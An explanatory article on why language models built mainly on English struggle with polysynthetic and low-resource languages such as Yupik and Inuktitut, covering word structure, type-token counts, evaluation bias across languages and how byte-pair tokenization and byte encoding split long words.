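# Do language models built on high-resource languages generalise to polysynthetic and low-resource languages?

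## What is a polysynthetic language, and how does its text differ from English?

In a polysynthetic language, a single word can combine many meaningful parts and express what English needs a sentence for. Examples include Inuktitut in Arctic Canada, the Yupik languages of Alaska and the Russian Far East, Mohawk in eastern North America, and Chukchi in Siberia. The linguist Peter Duponceau coined the term in 1819 for languages of North America, and linguists later extended it to languages of northern Australia, New Guinea and the Caucasus. Most of these languages have few speakers and little written text.

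Researchers design and train language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation, mostly on languages with plentiful text and fairly short words, above all English. They have to test whether the resulting methods also work on languages with a very different structure.

### From analytic to polysynthetic

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or a grammatical function. For example, "books" has two morphemes, "book" and "-s". Languages differ in how many morphemes they put into a word and in how clear the boundaries between those morphemes are. Aikhenvald's *Typological distinctions in word-formation* gives the Vietnamese, Hungarian and Russian examples below, and Arkadiev's *Polysynthesis* cites the Chukchi one.

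| Type | Language | Example | Piece by piece | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | Vietnamese | chị ấy quên | she, the one already mentioned, forget | "she forgets" |
| Agglutinative | Hungarian | ember-ek-nek | man, plural, to | "to men" |
| Fusional | Russian | košk-ami | cat, plural-and-with | "with cats" |
| Polysynthetic | Chukchi | tǝ-tor-taŋ-pǝlwǝntǝ-pojgǝ-pela-rkǝn | I, new, good, metal, spear, leave, present | "I am leaving a good new metal spear" |

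Vietnamese is an analytic language, and its verbs never change form. The same three-word sentence can mean "she has forgotten" or "she will forget", and a speaker who wants to be clear about time adds another word. Hungarian stacks endings that each do one job, so "-nek" means "to" in both the singular and the plural. Russian fuses meanings into a single ending, so "-ami" marks both the plural and "with" but can't be divided into a part for each. English leans towards the analytic end, with some fusion.

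Yupik words can have a more complex structure than the long Chukchi example. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (Schwartz, Tyers, Levin and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the word *mangteghaghrugllangllaghyunghitunga* ("I didn't want to make a huge house") from St. Lawrence Island Yupik, the language of an Alaskan island in the Bering Sea and the Russian coast opposite. The word is built up from left to right.

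| Morpheme | What it adds | Meaning so far |
|---|---|---|
| mangteghagh- | "house" | a house |
| -ghrugllag- | "big" | a huge house |
| -ngllagh- | "build"; turns the noun into a verb | make a huge house |
| -yug- | "want to" | want to make a huge house |
| -nghite- | "not" | not want to make a huge house |
| -tu- | marks a statement and an intransitive verb | (as above, now a statement) |
| -nga | "I" | I didn't want to make a huge house |

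Letters disappear at four of the six joins between morphemes. For example, "-nghite-" plus "-tu-" becomes "nghitu". A program that searched the word for the dictionary form of each morpheme would therefore miss several of them. This word is more complex than most. According to Schwartz and colleagues, a typical Yupik word has one root, up to three derivational morphemes (those that build a new word out of an old one) and one ending, though linguists have recorded words with seven derivational morphemes.

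### How the words get so long

In noun incorporation, a speaker puts a noun inside the verb, usually the noun for the thing acted on. The Chukchi word does this with "spear" and also includes the adjectives describing the spear. English has a few fixed cases such as "babysit", but "I am spear-leaving" would sound odd to an English speaker. *Polysynthesis* (Dahlstrom, 2020) reports four uses of incorporation identified by the linguist Marianne Mithun. The first turns a verb that needs an object into one that does not. The second moves a body part into the verb and makes its owner the object. The third moves known information into the background of a story. In the fourth, the verb contains a general noun such as "fish" while a separate word names the kind of fish. Mithun argued that a language with a later use also has all the earlier ones.

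In the Yupik house-word, "-ngllagh-" is a suffix rather than a verb root, so the word is not a case of incorporation, though it looks like one. Yupik has many suffixes with meanings that English expresses with full verbs. Arkadiev cites *qaya-ngqer-tua*, "I have a kayak", from Central Alaskan Yup'ik, a sister language.

Verbs in polysynthetic languages also tend to agree with several participants. An English verb agrees only with its subject, and only minimally, as in "she paints". In Dalabon, a language of northern Australia, the word *kah-marne-yerrûh-ye-rrudjm-inj* means "he kept bringing them back for me", and its first morpheme stands for both "he" and "me". Adyghe, a language of the Caucasus, can mark up to four participants on one verb, as Dahlstrom notes. With six choices for the subject and six for the object, a verb can need about thirty forms in a single tense, compared with two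 in English.

Thirty forms could still be printed as a list, but productive derivation makes the list open-ended. Derivation builds a new word from an old one, as "-ish" makes "reddish" from "red", and it is productive when speakers apply it freely to new cases. Arkadiev gives an example from Central Alaskan Yup'ik, in which *quya-yuumi-it-u-a* means "I don't want to be thankful". One more suffix gives "I didn't want to be thankful", another gives "I guess I didn't want to be thankful", and each is still one word. West Greenlandic has 400 to 500 affixes (prefixes and suffixes) by Aikhenvald's count. If only twenty suffixes could follow a given stem, and twenty could follow each result, adding three in a row would yield 8,000 forms of one root, not counting endings for person.

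Reference works also do not fully specify which combinations speakers allow. According to the dictionary and grammar of St. Lawrence Island Yupik, the suffix *-pag-*, "intensively", attaches only to verbs, but *A Digital Corpus of St. Lawrence Island Yupik* (2021) reports it on the noun for "spoon".

### A disputed label

Linguists do not agree on what makes a language polysynthetic. In 1960 Joseph Greenberg proposed dividing the number of morphemes in a text by the number of words, and calling the language polysynthetic if the result is 3.0 or more. Arkadiev objects that the cut-off is arbitrary and that an average does not show how words are put together. The later definitions he reviews use different criteria. Nicholas Evans and Hans-Jürgen Sasse require a word that expresses an action and all its participants and can stand alone as an utterance. Johanna Mattissen looks for productive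 affixes with concrete, word-like meanings, and does not require agreement. Mark Baker requires the verb to express its participants, by agreement or by incorporation, which excludes Inuktitut, a standard case for nearly everyone else. Fernando Zúñiga doubts that the term is defined well enough to be useful.

Even the ranking of languages depends on what one counts. Bickel and Nichols, in *Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*, counted the grammatical categories, such as tense or agreement, that each language's most heavily inflected verb form can carry. Vietnamese scores 0, English 2 and Koasati, a language of the southern United States, up to 13. About two thirds of their 145 languages score between 4 and 8, so English falls below the usual range. West Greenlandic has some of the longest words in the world but scores an ordinary 4 to 5, because the survey leaves out derivation, which gives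 Greenlandic words their length.

The dispute over how to define polysynthesis matters little for work on language models, because researchers can count the distinct word forms in a model's data, and how often each occurs, without settling the definition.

### Complex words and scarce text are different problems

A low-resource language has little digital text, annotated data or software, whatever its grammar. People often confuse this with having complex morphology, because some languages, such as Yupik, have both. Turkish is a standard example of an agglutinative language, but it has plenty of text. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez, 2024) draws on 2.6 billion running words of Turkish web text and another 1.8 billion of tweets. Finnish also has long words and plenty of text. Schwartz and colleagues point out that researchers often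 treat Turkish and Finnish as extremes of complexity, when they are closer to the world average.

Analytic languages with little digital text are also common. Igbo, a major language of Nigeria, has far less digital text than English and is almost entirely analytic by Aikhenvald's account, so long words would not explain a model's poor performance on it.

Whether a language is "low-resource" also depends on the task and the kind of text. Joanis, Knowles and colleagues (2020), in *The Nunavut Hansard Inuktitut–English Parallel Corpus 3.0 with Preliminary Machine Translation Results*, released about 1.3 million matched sentence pairs from the proceedings of the Legislative Assembly of Nunavut, a territory in northern Canada. They describe this as a move away from low-resource status for translation between these two languages in this domain. The corpus does little to help someone translate an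 Inuktitut novel. The St. Lawrence Island Yupik book collection that Schwartz and colleagues assembled has 214,090 running words, less than a ten-thousandth of the Turkish web text.

### Why a model has to see things often

A language model learns from examples to assign probabilities to sequences of text. Given "have a great", it should rate "trip" as a likely next word and "tardigrade" as an unlikely one. The oldest kind counts how often each sequence occurs in its training text, so it gives a probability of zero to any sequence that does not occur there, unless its designers reserve some probability for unseen sequences. Neural models do better because they represent each unit as a list of numbers and adjust those numbers during training. "Great" and "wonderful" end up with similar lists, so what the model learns about one helps with the other. But the numbers for a unit only become useful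 after the unit has appeared in a fair number of contexts, so the model learns very little about a unit that occurs once.

If a model's units are words, how well it learns depends heavily on how often each word form recurs. In English, a model can treat "dog" and "dogs" as unrelated and lose little, because both are common. Current models mostly use tokens, which are often pieces of words, and this reduces the problem of rare word forms but does not remove it.

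### What the counts show

The usual measure is the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct word forms (types) in a text divided by the number of running words (tokens). "The dog saw the cat" has four types and five tokens, so its ratio is 0.8. Schwartz and colleagues counted the types and tokens in several texts that exist in both a polysynthetic and a more familiar language. The last column below was calculated from their figures by division.

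| Text | Language | Running words | Types | Type-token ratio | Running words per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunavut Hansard | Inuktitut | 10,869,995 | 1,563,883 | 0.144 | 7 |
| Nunavut Hansard | English | 20,367,595 | 59,234 | 0.003 | 344 |
| New Testament | St. Lawrence Island Yupik | 119,482 | 32,532 | 0.272 | 3.7 |
| New Testament | English | 273,064 | 9,071 | 0.033 | 30 |
| Bible | Guaraní | 629,099 | 45,766 | 0.073 | 14 |
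| Bible | Spanish | 822,192 | 31,625 | 0.038 | 26 |

The Nunavut Hansard is the official record of Nunavut's legislative assembly. In an early version of the corpus that Joanis and colleagues released, the Inuktitut side has about half as many running words as the English side, because each word expresses more, but 26 times as many distinct word forms (types). An English type occurs 344 times on average and an Inuktitut type seven times, even though the corpus is very large by the standards of these languages. Polysynthesis comes in degrees. For example, Guaraní, the most widely used indigenous language of Paraguay, has a ratio of types to running words only about twice that of Spanish.

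Inconsistent spelling accounts for some of the Inuktitut figure. Joanis and colleagues did not check or standardise the spelling, and the speakers and transcribers come from different dialect areas, so one word can appear as several types. Spelling seems unlikely to explain most of a 26-fold gap, though. Joanis and colleagues also report fewer words, 8.1 million in Inuktitut and 17.3 million in English, probably because Schwartz and colleagues count punctuation marks.

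Text length needs more care, because the type-token ratio falls as a text grows. The number of types *V* in a text of *L* running words roughly follows Heaps' law,

*V* = α*L*^β,

where α and β are constants for the text and β is below 1. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found values of β between 0.53 and 0.61 in six very large English, Spanish and Turkish collections. At 0.6, ten times as much text brings only four times as many types, and the ratio drops by more than half. So one should not set a ratio from a short text beside one from a long text. Even translations of the same book differ in length: the English New Testament has more than twice as many running words as the Yupik one. If one cut the English down to the Yupik length, Heaps' law with β at 0.6 puts its ratio at about 0.046 instead of 0.033. The Yupik ratio would then be six times the English one and not eight. The gap shrinks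 a little and stays.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly words are spread. In any text, a few words are very frequent and a large share of the types occur exactly once. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues compared equal amounts of Twitter text, 1.8 billion running words in each language. English had 2.8 million types, of which 50 percent occurred once. Spanish had 4.3 million (59 percent) and Turkish had 13.3 million (62 percent). Many of the types that occurred once will be typing errors and invented spellings, but Turkish, which is not polysynthetic, still had nearly six times as many of them as English.

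Schwartz and colleagues say that polysynthetic languages have a very high number of words that occur only once. If 62 percent of the distinct words in the Yupik New Testament occurred once, as in Turkish tweets, there would be about 20,000 such words, and they would make up one running word in six. At the 50 percent share found in English tweets, once-only words would make up about one running word in sixty in the English New Testament. Because the shares come from tweets, these estimates show only the rough size of the contrast in a small text.

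In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good showed that the proportion of a text made up of words that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next word will be new to the text. By this estimate, a model that had learned whole words from the Yupik New Testament would meet an unknown word about once every six words in further text of the same kind, compared with about once every sixty for a model that had learned from the English version.

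The unknown words would also differ in kind. An unfamiliar word in English is usually a new stem, such as a name or technical term, which a human reader may not know either. In Yupik, it is often a new combination of morphemes that have each occurred many times. A Yupik speaker understands it at once, but a model that treats words as wholes cannot use those earlier occurrences to interpret it.

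## Why are these languages used to test models?

Researchers test models on polysynthetic languages to expose hidden dependence on the structure of languages like English. For example, a model that treats words as wholes works tolerably well in English and badly in Yupik, even though nobody wrote a rule of English into it. The linguist Emily Bender set out this reasoning in 2009, when machine learning had already largely replaced hand-written grammars in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language.

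### Hidden dependence on English

Advocates of machine learning often called their methods language-independent. They reasoned that a program that learns from text contains no rules of any particular language, so it needs only enough text to work in a new one. Bender (2009), in *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent*, objected that such a method may still owe its success to traits of the language its developers worked with.

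Her first example is the n-gram model, an older kind of language model that counts short word sequences. It does well in English partly because English words have few forms. English also puts much of its grammar into short separate words such as "not" and "I", which the model can count like any others. In the Yupik house-word their counterparts are suffixes, which a model of whole words can't represent. Fixed word order helps too, because an n-gram model can link two words only if both fall within its window of a few words. *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP* (Bender, 2011) adds Khudanpur's counter-argument that order within phrases stays fairly stable even where whole phrases move around, so free word order may do less harm than expected.

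Developers design language models partly by trial and error, keeping the ideas that raise the score on their test data. If the data are in English, the ideas they keep suit English. Bender calls this "overfitting", a term that normally describes a model that has learned quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

A program by Dasgupta and Ng shows how specific the dependence can be. It divides words into morphemes without any examples of correct divisions, and its developers tested it on English, Bengali, Finnish and Turkish, a better selection than most. It beat the best systems from a 2006 competition on Finnish and Turkish, but scored only about 66 out of 100 on each, compared with 79 on English. Bender suspects two causes. The program identifies a suffix when the same word also occurs without it, as "walk" does beside "walking", and Finnish and Turkish verbs appear without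 a suffix much less often than English ones. Many of their suffixes also change vowels to match the root. The Turkish plural, for example, is "-ler" in *evler* ("houses") and "-lar" in *atlar* ("horses"). The program allows for changes in roots but not in suffixes, so it could treat these as two unrelated endings. Bender says this is speculation, and she ran no experiment to check it.

She also concedes that some languages are harder for some tasks. Programs that convert letters to sounds do worse on English than on German, Dutch or French, because English spelling is less regular. This is hard to reconcile with her criterion that a truly language-independent system works equally well across languages, which she loosened in 2011 to "equally (or nearly equally)". She asks developers only to check whether their design contains assumptions that fail for a language before they blame the language.

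Nobody can tell from a program's code how well it works on a given language. A program may run on Turkish text without working well on it. Bender therefore wants tests on several unlike languages, ideally including some that the developers did not use while building the system. She surveyed 217 papers from two conferences, held in 2008 and 2009, and only 2 met this ideal. At one of the conferences, 45 papers studied only English, and 33 of them never said so directly. Her advice to always name the language became known as the "Bender Rule" in 2019. Her article *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, published that year in the online magazine The Gradient, lists traits of English that many languages lack. The table below compares some of these with the traits of polysynthetic languages.

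| Trait of English | What a design may take for granted | A polysynthetic language without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces mark off fairly small units | A word is a useful unit to count | One Yupik word can hold a sentence |
| Few forms per word | Each form occurs often | Inuktitut forms recur far less often than English ones in the Nunavut Hansard |
| Fairly fixed word order | Position shows who did what | Mohawk speakers can put subject, verb and object in any order |
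| One standard spelling | A word has one written form | Spelling in the Inuktitut Hansard varies |
| Vast amounts of text | A model can train on billions of words | The St. Lawrence Island Yupik book collection has about 200,000 |

Bender's worked examples stop at agglutinative languages, and *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* extends the argument to polysynthetic ones. Schwartz and colleagues say that the habit of treating "dog" and "dogs" as unrelated words assumes that a root has a limited number of forms and that most of those forms appear in a large enough collection of text. Productive derivation in Yupik violates both assumptions. Developers usually handle complex words by reducing them to a dictionary form or splitting them into pieces, but Schwartz and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. If Turkish and Finnish are near the world average in morphological complexity,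 as they say, a method that succeeds on them can handle fairly ordinary languages but remains untested on the most complex ones.

A single polysynthetic language can't represent all of them. Yupik builds its words almost entirely with suffixes, so a method that handles Yupik might still fail on Mohawk, which also uses many prefixes.

### Which languages researchers test on

Most NLP research still tests on English alone. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 7,906 papers, mostly accepted ones, from NLP conferences and review rounds between 2023 and 2025. The model labelled 6,152 of them (78 percent) as studying only English and 350 (4 percent) as studying one other language, which was Chinese in about half the cases. Its labels matched human ones on 93 of 100 papers. Bender found that 63 percent of single-language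 studies at a 2008 conference were on English, but the two counts used methods too different to show a trend.

The supply of data is just as uneven. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by their labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages. The bottom class, with virtually no data, holds 2,191 languages, or 88 percent, and the top class holds seven. The paper also compares the classes using a database of grammatical features. Of the 1,139 values that these features can take, 549 occur only in the three classes with the least data. This overstates the gap somewhat, since four narrow features to do with negation supply 89 of the 549. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models for 6,003 languages on Hugging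 Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. It finds none for 2,171 of them, and the concentration on a few languages grew between 2020 and 2025. A listing shows only that somebody worked on a language, so the number of languages with a usable model is probably lower than the number with a listed one.

Standard tests cover few languages. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that the established tests of question answering covered 17 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, and those of inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) covered 15. Tests of inflection (producing the right form of a word) covered over 140, because experts can assemble small, careful datasets for this task.

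Researchers also have little incentive to study more languages. Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages earned no more citations, and that the size of the speakers' economy predicted the number of papers on a language better than the number of speakers did. Reviewers can also discourage work on languages other than English. Barkhordar and colleagues' model detected bias about the choice of language in 14.8 percent of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4 percent for papers on English alone. The most common complaint was that the authors had not shown that their method worked in other languages, although they had never claimed it would. The same complaint is fair when authors do claim generality, and it was not counted as bias in those cases, so the figures don't show how often reviewers rightly raise it about English-only papers.

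Some researchers do claim a broad sample, usually by calling their languages "typologically diverse" (varied in structure). Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, examined 110 papers that made this claim and found no shared definition. One sample consisted of English, French and Spanish. The papers that listed their languages used a median of 11. English appeared most often, in 63 papers, and no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten.

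Testing a model on an unbalanced sample of languages can make it look better than it is. Ploeger and colleagues re-examined XTREME-R, a popular set of multilingual tests in which most languages rely strongly on suffixes and none relies strongly on prefixes. On one task, finding the translation of a sentence, a widely used model averaged 77 percent over 41 languages. When they averaged within each type of inflection first and then across the types, so that each type counted equally, the result was 65 percent. The size of that drop depends heavily on a single language, which scored 31 percent and was the only one of its type. But 21 of the 25 averages they recalculated fell, so the direction is fairly consistent. Adding languages doesn't fix this if the new ones resemble the old. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) gives two procedures for picking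 languages that differ as much as possible, and the resulting samples gave a more realistic estimate of how far a method generalises than samples chosen for convenience did.

### What a bad score proves

Testing models on a wider sample of languages will reveal more failures, which then need explaining. According to Joshi and colleagues, Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, has nine feature values that are absent from every language in the three better-supplied classes, including its relative Arabic. When a multilingual system had to match English sentences with their translations, its error rate was 61 percent for Amharic and 8 percent for Arabic. Joshi and colleagues attribute this gap to the unfamiliar features. But Amharic also has much less text than Arabic and uses a different script, and either difference could produce such a gap.

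A bad score in Yupik or Inuktitut has even more possible explanations.

| Possible cause | How it lowers the score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Word structure | Each word form occurs too rarely to learn | Compare with a language that has simple words and equally little text |
| Amount of text | The model sees too few examples of anything | Cut a better-supplied language down to the same size |
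| Script and encoding | The same content takes up more bytes, so less of it fits into a fixed budget | Convert the text to Latin letters, or match the budgets by content |
| Spelling | One word appears in several written forms | Standardise the spelling before training |
| Subject matter | A model trained on scripture has to handle conversation | Test on the kind of text the model trained on |
| Metric | The score penalises long words | Score by characters as well |
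| Test set | The reference answers contain errors or unnatural translations | Ask speakers to correct them |

Metrics that count matching words can penalise the same translation error more heavily in a polysynthetic language than in English. Suppose a system gets everything right in "I didn't want to make a huge house" except the word "want". In English, seven of the eight words match the reference translation. In Yupik, the whole sentence is one word, so the same mistake results in a score of zero. BLEU, a standard automatic score for translation, has this problem because it counts matching word sequences.

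Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, surveyed research on performance gaps between languages and concluded that the gaps often shrink once researchers equalise encoding, tokenisation and the amount of data. Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining gap is due to word structure. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, argue that studies of this question contradict one another because their experiments don't separate the possible causes.

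### Separating complex words from scarce text

Word structure and data scarcity are the hardest pair of factors to separate, because most polysynthetic languages also have little data. Comparing four languages can separate them. The scores in brackets are invented to show how the comparison works.

| | Much text | Little text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple words | Vietnamese (80) | Igbo (70) |
| Complex words | Hungarian (75) | West Greenlandic (40) |

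Vietnamese and Hungarian are in the same resource class in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, so the 5-point gap between them would reflect the effect of word structure when text is plentiful. The 30-point gap between Igbo and Greenlandic would reflect the same effect when text is scarce. Comparing the languages within each row shows the effect of scarcity, a loss of 10 points for simple words and 35 for complex ones. The difference between the two word-structure gaps, 30 − 5 = 25 points, is the additional loss when complex words and scarce text occur together. Schwartz and colleagues expect such an effect because they say small collections of text greatly magnify the difficulty of polysynthetic languages.

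Studies that compare English with Yupik use languages from opposite corners of the table, which differ in both word structure and amount of training data. With the invented scores, that comparison would show a 40-point gap but not how much of it comes from each difference.

All four languages use the Latin alphabet, so Igbo is a better choice than Lao, which also has simple words and little data but uses its own script and puts no spaces between words. The languages still differ in other ways, such as the subject matter of their texts and how closely each resembles those a model already knows, so a real study would need several languages in each cell. Hungarian fills the cell for complex words and much text, although it is agglutinative rather than polysynthetic, because no polysynthetic language has a comparable amount of general text. The Inuktitut Hansard comes closest, but it covers only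 parliamentary business.

A cleaner way to measure the effect of scarce data is to train on all the Hungarian text, then on a sample as small as the Greenlandic collection. This changes only the amount of text and keeps the language, script and test set the same. The Hungarian sample should match the Greenlandic collection in content rather than word count, for example by using translations of the same book, because polysynthetic languages need fewer words for the same content.

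If a method fails on Greenlandic and nobody has run these comparisons, its developers can still reply that they only claimed it would work given enough text. The failure may not count against that claim, as a failure on Hungarian, which has more text, would. This reply is little use to Greenlandic speakers, who don't have enough text, and developers who say their method needs little data can't make it.

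## What happens when a long word is split into tokens?

A model that splits long words into pieces can reuse what it has learned about a morpheme if the pieces match the morphemes. Usually they match only by chance. The tokenizer, the program that splits words, uses a fixed list of tokens that its developers build without grammatical information, by counting which letters occur together in a large sample of text.

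### Byte-pair encoding

The most common way to build the list is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method of data compression. It has four steps.

1. Split the training text into words and the words into single characters. These characters are the first tokens.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs inside a word.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new token wherever it occurs, and add that token to the list.
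4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has the desired length.

Suppose the training text consists of "dog" six times, "dogs" three times, "dots" twice, "cats" four times and "can" once. The first four merges are:

| Merge | Times the pair occurs | How the words are now divided |
|---|---|---|
| d + o | 11 | do g, do g s, do t s, c a t s, c a n |
| do + g | 9 | dog, dog s, do t s, c a t s, c a n |
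| t + s | 6 | dog, dog s, do ts, c a ts, c a n |
| c + a | 5 | dog, dog s, do ts, ca ts, ca n |

"Dogs" is now split into its two morphemes, but "cats" is not, because "t" and "s" happened to occur together often. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "cat" becomes "ca t". A fifth merge would turn "cats" into a single token, and "cat" and "cats" would then share no tokens.

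Tokenization does little harm in English. A tokenizer learns tens of thousands of merges, so "cat" and "cats" each get their own token, and both appear often enough in the training data for the model to learn that they are related. Inuktitut word forms recur far less often, so the model has less chance to learn the connections between them.

### A word that no cut can restore

The Inuktitut word *saviggirunnaqtutit* means "you can bring your knife". Elsner and Needle (2023) divide it into four morphemes in *Translating a low-resource language using GPT-3 and a human-readable dictionary*.

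| Dictionary form | Meaning | What remains in the word | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| savik | knife | savi | "k" disappears before -ggiq |
| -ggiq | bring along | ggi | "q" merges with the following "r" |
| -runnaq | be able to | runnaq | begins with "r" because -ggiq ends in "q" |
| -tutit | you | tutit | no change |

The best possible split is *savi-ggi-runnaq-tutit*, and two of its four pieces differ from their dictionary forms. A model that has learned the token "savik" from texts about knives must learn separately that "savi" can mean the same thing.

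The suffix for "be able to" changes shape too. *Inuktut Uqausiliurut* (2020), an affix dictionary from Nunavut's Inuit language authority, Inuit Uqausinginnik Taiguusiliuqtiit, lists it under *-junnaq-*, the form it takes after a vowel. It becomes *-tunnaq-* after "t", *-gunnaq-* after "k" and *-runnaq-* after "q". A speaker addressing three or more people therefore says *anijunnaqtusi* for "you can leave" and *pisugunnaqtusi* for "you can walk". The final "q" of the suffix *-ggiq-* also changes, becoming "r" in *nasaggirlutit* ("bring your hat") and disappearing in *panaggilaaqtunga* ("I will bring a snow knife").

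BPE often fails to split words into their morphemes, even where no sounds change. The workshop report *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* shows how tokenizers trained on the Inuktitut side of the Nunavut Hansard split two words that share the ending *-vita* ("are we ...?").

| Size of the token list | "are we looking at" | "are we waiting for" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct division | qimirru vita | utaqqi vita |
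| 500 | qi mi r ru vi ta | uta qq i vi ta |
| 5,000 | qimirru vi ta | utaqq ivi ta |
| 15,000 | qimirru vi ta | utaqqivi ta |
| 30,000 | qimirru vita | utaqqivi ta |

With a 30,000-token vocabulary, the tokenizer splits one word at the correct boundary but not the other, so what the model learns about the token "vita" from the first word does not carry over directly to the second.

Those tokenizers were at least trained on Inuktitut. Large language models normally use one list of tokens for all their languages, and developers build it mostly from English and other high-resource languages. The list therefore contains pieces that are frequent in English, such as "sav" from "save" and "tut" from "tutor". An invented but plausible split of the knife-word is *sav-igg-ir-unn-aq-tut-it*. None of the seven tokens is a morpheme of the word. The morpheme for "can" is split across three tokens, one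 of which also contains part of the morpheme for "bring". The last token is the English word "it", which appears millions of times in the model's training data with a different meaning. A model can learn to interpret such sequences from context, as it does with ambiguous English words, but it needs examples, and it has few in Inuktitut.

### Tokens per word

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is the usual measure of how finely a tokenizer splits words in a language. For the tokenizer of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports a fertility of 1.3 for English, 1.5 for French, 1.7 for German, and between 2.2 and 3.7 for Czech and Polish.

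*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares fertility, the number of tokens per word, to an exchange rate. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and its developers can train it on only a limited number in total. The same number of tokens holds a fifth as much text in a language at five tokens per word as in a language at one. Users of high-fertility languages also pay more, because companies charge by the token. *The Token Tax* (2025) calculates that doubling fertility doubles both the price and the waiting time. Across ten models and 16 African languages, it also finds that accuracy falls as fertility rises. Languages with high fertility also tend to have little training text, which could explain part of the fall.

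Fertility also exaggerates how many extra tokens a polysynthetic language needs to express the same content. In the invented split, the knife-word has seven tokens, compared with an average of 1.3 per word for English. But its English translation has five words, each probably one token, so the Inuktitut version is only 40 percent longer. Since the Nunavut Hansard has about half as many running words in Inuktitut as in English, a tokenizer could use twice as many tokens per word in Inuktitut and still produce texts of about equal length. Comparing the total number of tokens in a text and its translation is fairer.

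The highest token counts per word have more to do with script than with word structure. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared 11 tokenizers on 22 languages. Zulu, Xhosa and Shona, which are agglutinative and use the Latin alphabet, need two to three tokens per word. Amharic and Tigrinya, written in the Ethiopic script, need six to ten with most tokenizers. Texts in N'Ko, a West African script, need 8.7 to 10.9 across all 11 tokenizers. Google's Gemma 4 needs only 2.8 for the Ethiopic languages because its vocabulary of 262,000 tokens includes many Ethiopic ones.

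Sometimes a programming choice causes words to be split into too many tokens. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* describes an English–Nepali tokenizer that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Its developers assumed it had seen too little Nepali and twice added more, with no effect. The cause was a rule inherited from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that divides text into words before BPE begins. The rule defines a word as a run of letters, but Unicode classes Nepali vowel signs as marks, so the tokenizer cut each word at every vowel sign. BPE merges only within the pieces this rule produces, so it could not rejoin them. Newer rules avoid this problem, and it does not affect Inuktitut syllabic characters because they count as letters.

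### The byte premium

Many Inuktitut speakers write in syllabics, a script in which most characters stand for a consonant and a vowel together. UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and three for a syllabic character. The knife-word has 11 syllabic characters.

| Text | Characters | Bytes per character | Bytes | Bytes compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
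| You can bring your knife | 24 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| saviggirunnaqtutit | 18 | 1 | 18 | 0.75 |
| ᓴᕕᒡᒋᕈᓐᓇᖅᑐᑎᑦ | 11 | 3 | 33 | 1.4 |

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, call the ratio in the last column the byte premium: how many times more bytes a language needs than English to store the same content. It is the product of two ratios,

byte premium = (bytes per character ÷ bytes per English character) × (characters ÷ English characters for the same content).

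For the word in syllabics this gives 3 × 11/24, or about 1.4. The premium is well below three, even though each character takes three bytes, because each character expresses more than a Latin letter does. A single word can't establish the premium for Inuktitut as a whole, but a short translated text nearly could. Premiums that Arnett and her co-authors calculated from 100 lines per language pair correlated at 0.955 with those from a far larger collection.

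In their figures, the premium has little to do with long words. Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish have premiums of 1.02 to 1.06. Vietnamese and Igbo, which have simple words, are both at 1.35, probably because many of their letters carry accents that take extra bytes. Georgian is at 4.34 and Burmese at 5.10. A gigabyte of Georgian contains about as much as 230 megabytes of English, so comparing training data by file size overestimates how much Georgian a model was trained on. *Goldfish* (2024), a set of small models for 350 languages, corrected for this by dividing file sizes by the premium. It is less clear how much the correction matters for performance. When Arnett and colleagues predicted the benchmark scores of ten models from the amount of training data, the corrected amounts gave better predictions than the raw ones, but not significantly.

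Many current tokenizers run BPE on bytes instead of characters so that they can represent any text. When a sequence is too rare in the tokenizer's training data to get its own token, the tokenizer falls back on single bytes, as the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains. A tokenizer with no merges for syllabics would split the knife-word into 33 tokens. A few merges would reduce that number, but Shani and colleagues point out that a token can then contain only part of a character, and that unrelated characters can share tokens because they share bytes.

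The four forms of "be able to" also look less alike in syllabics than in Latin letters, where they all contain *unnaq*. In syllabics the first character stands for *ju*, *tu*, *gu* or *ru*, and Unicode gives each its own code, so the forms share only the characters for *nnaq*. A tokenizer that works with whole characters cannot separate the changing consonant from the constant vowel. *FIDEL* (2026) addresses the same problem in the Ethiopic script by separating consonants from vowels before tokenization. For Inuktitut, researchers can convert the text to Latin letters, as Schwartz and colleagues did with the Hansard.

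### Cutting closer to the morphemes

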